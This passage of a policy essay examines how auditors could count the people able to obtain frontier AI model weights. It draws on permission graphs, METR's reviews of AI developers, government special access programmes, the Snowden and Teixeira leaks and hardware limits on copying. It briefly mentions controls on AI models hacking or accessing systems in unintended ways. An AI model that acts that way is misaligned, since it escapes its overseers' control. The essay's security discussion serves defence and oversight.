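A complete permission graph shows an attacker whose account to take over and what to do next. Giving a copy to an auditor creates another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive either time, but it considered both near-misses.

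Auditors' own accounts are also a risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, lists stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended among the dangers. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. An auditor who can obtain the weights during the audit belongs in the effective count.

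These are good reasons to keep the graph on the developer's premises, but they don't rule out an audit. Auditors could work on the developer's computers, leave the graph there, and publish only totals, since a detail such as "three storage administrators" would show an attacker where to start. The developer's security team needs such a graph anyway to find and close routes, so it could be stolen even if the developer refused an audit.

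METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a precedent for publishing conclusions without all the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This arrangement would suit a count better than it suits a judgement about AI research, because a total can be meaningful without the names behind it. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, who could make that easier by publishing the counting rule, the date, both bounds, the number of tests and the kinds of system left out.

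The auditor could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the graph, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would change if anyone altered the file. If someone later stole the weights, investigators could use the fingerprint to check that the developer had shown them the audited graph, then see whether it contained the thief's route.

### Quotas and administrators in government

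The US government already limits the number of people who know certain secrets. Special access programmes protect information that officials consider too sensitive for the ordinary classification system. Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, the number of people with access to such a programme should ordinarily be "reasonably small". Some programmes enforce this with billets, which are approved positions. When every billet is full, a new person has to wait for a vacancy or for approval of another billet.

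Managers must justify each billet they add, which an ordinary access list does not require. But a quota on billets caps only the nominal count, the number of people a programme has formally admitted. Two leaks from American intelligence systems show how much administrators can access, although neither directly tests such a quota.

Edward Snowden, a contractor and system administrator in Hawaii, took a large number of documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. According to the security company Sophos, he combined his own access with credentials that he persuaded colleagues to give him. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues or stealing passwords. If Sophos is right, an effective count would have had to include routes through those colleagues' accounts; otherwise, his own access as an administrator was enough.

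Jack Teixeira, who did computer maintenance for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. He had a top-secret clearance and authorised access to the network, so he didn't need a hidden chain of permissions. His job did not require him to read the intelligence reports, and superiors had warned him about doing so, but he kept his access. A search for unlisted people would not have flagged him if the official list included everyone cleared to use the network. An auditor would also have had to check whether each person on the list needed access.

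After Snowden's leaks, the NSA tried to reduce the number of people with privileged access. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the agency's 40 security initiatives. Motherboard reported from the declassified version that the NSA "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from some users and had them reapply over the next three months. The agency couldn't tell the inspectors how many users it had removed, or how many had privileged access before and after. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. According to the Washington Free Beacon, officials said they had lost the manually kept spreadsheet that tracked these users.

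So an agency with a strong motive and a mandate to cut access could not produce even a nominal count. An AI developer should find a nominal count easier to produce, because software can export a cloud system's permissions. The inspectors' other findings are probably more relevant. Government Executive (2017) reported that the NSA had failed to secure server racks consistently and had not fully introduced two-stage authentication for its high-level administrators. An analyst working from the agency's plans would have included both barriers in the graph, and the resulting count would have been too low.

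The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) concluded that the NSA had carried out two of the seven initiatives effectively and made progress on two more. The government published the findings in redacted form, which shows that an outside body can report on access to very sensitive systems without revealing how they are laid out.

### Who could audit an AI developer now?

METR's 2026 reviews don't appear to count who can obtain the weights, but they show how much developers will let an outsider see. For the sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. Some of these private answers led METR to drop or soften objections. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future.

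METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them had the right to approve publication, but each could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. A similar option would badly weaken an audit of a cap, because the companies with the most people over the limit would have the most reason to leave, and the public wouldn't know they had.

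The reviews also vary in what reviewers could inspect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers who see only a report can judge its reasoning but can't find an unlisted copy of the weights. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an arrangement in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's, which is much better for an audit of access. Even that might not be enough, since an ordinary employee can't export a list of every permission in the company.

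*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These criticisms matter more when an auditor reports that no path exists than when it confirms one, because another tester can check a confirmed path, while a finding of no path depends on how hard the auditor looked. If a cap is to have consequences, somebody other than the developer should choose the auditor and decide when the work is complete.

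The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers another opportunity to verify a cap. The six AI companies that signed it on 29 September 2026 agreed to set up internal controls and an internal team to check them, hire an external auditor, and have a board committee provide oversight. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that the companies must hire the auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

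The accord may not lead anyone to count who can obtain the weights. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls that mainly concern how models behave, including whether they hack or access systems in unintended ways. But an auditor checking for such access would want to know which systems a model's agents can reach, and finding out takes much of the same permission data as counting who can obtain the weights. Once the auditor has built the permission graph, searching it backwards from the weights would add little work. The companies could include such a count in the January standards.

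According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the government may let the companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, which could leave the industry in charge of the standards. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They expect security certification run by the AI industry to have weaker requirements and less compliance than rules the government enforces. Their design for a government system includes in-person inspections, government attempts to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for enforcing a cap, because an employee may know about a shared password or an unrecorded copy.

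### Limits built into hardware

If the hardware makes copying impossible or very slow, the number of people with permission to read the weights matters less. A limit on all data leaving a weight store, like the one RAND describes, works no matter how many people have a route to the weights. If a device enforces the limit physically, an inspector would need only to check that device and look for other cables out of the store, which is far less work than tracing thousands of policies.

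Limiting outgoing data works better for computers used to store or study weights than for those used to sell access to the model. If a popular model gives a billion answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, it sends out two terabytes a day. A limit high enough to allow that would also allow someone to copy out a one-terabyte model in half a day, so the developer would need some way to distinguish weights from answers.

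Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted avoids this problem. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked processors that protect data while using it fourth among the most important priorities for AI security, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. Some of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells security audits, but no disclosed conflict would explain the interest in hardware.

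With a module of this kind, someone who copied the stored file would get only encrypted data. A count would still be necessary, but it would start with the decryption keys and the software that the module accepts. If releasing a key requires three of five custodians, nobody can obtain the weights alone by that route. But an engineer who can approve new software for the module without anyone else's approval may be able to make it output the weights, and so may anyone who can take over that engineer's account. The list of people to examine would probably be much shorter than the list of people who maintain a training cluster.

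Gekker and colleagues describe the module as something engineers still have to design and build, so a developer can't rely on it yet. It would also need to withstand tampering by people who can open the machine, and to work during training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange data about the model. Until such a module exists, unencrypted weights will often be on machines that many engineers can log in to, and an auditor will have to count those engineers.
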